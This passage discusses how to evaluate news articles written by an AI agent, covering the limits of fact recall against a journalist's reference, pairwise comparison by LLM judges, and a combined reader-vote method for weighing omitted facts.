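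Recall can catch this kind of omission because the journalist included the deaths in the reference. But recall gives every fact equal weight, so if the reference has twelve facts, leaving out the deaths lowers recall only from 1.00 to 0.92. Someone has to check which facts are missing or weight the facts by importance. Recall also can't detect an omission that the journalist made too.

Comparing two articles side by side can also expose a missing fact, but only if one of them includes it. In *Judging the Judges*, four LLM judges preferred a complete answer to a shortened version of it 88–100% of the time.

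An evaluator could combine the two approaches by asking readers to choose between an agent's article and a journalist's, then showing them the facts that only the journalist included and asking whether they would change their vote. If few would, the omissions probably didn't matter to them, but if many would, the first vote overstated the quality of the agent's article.
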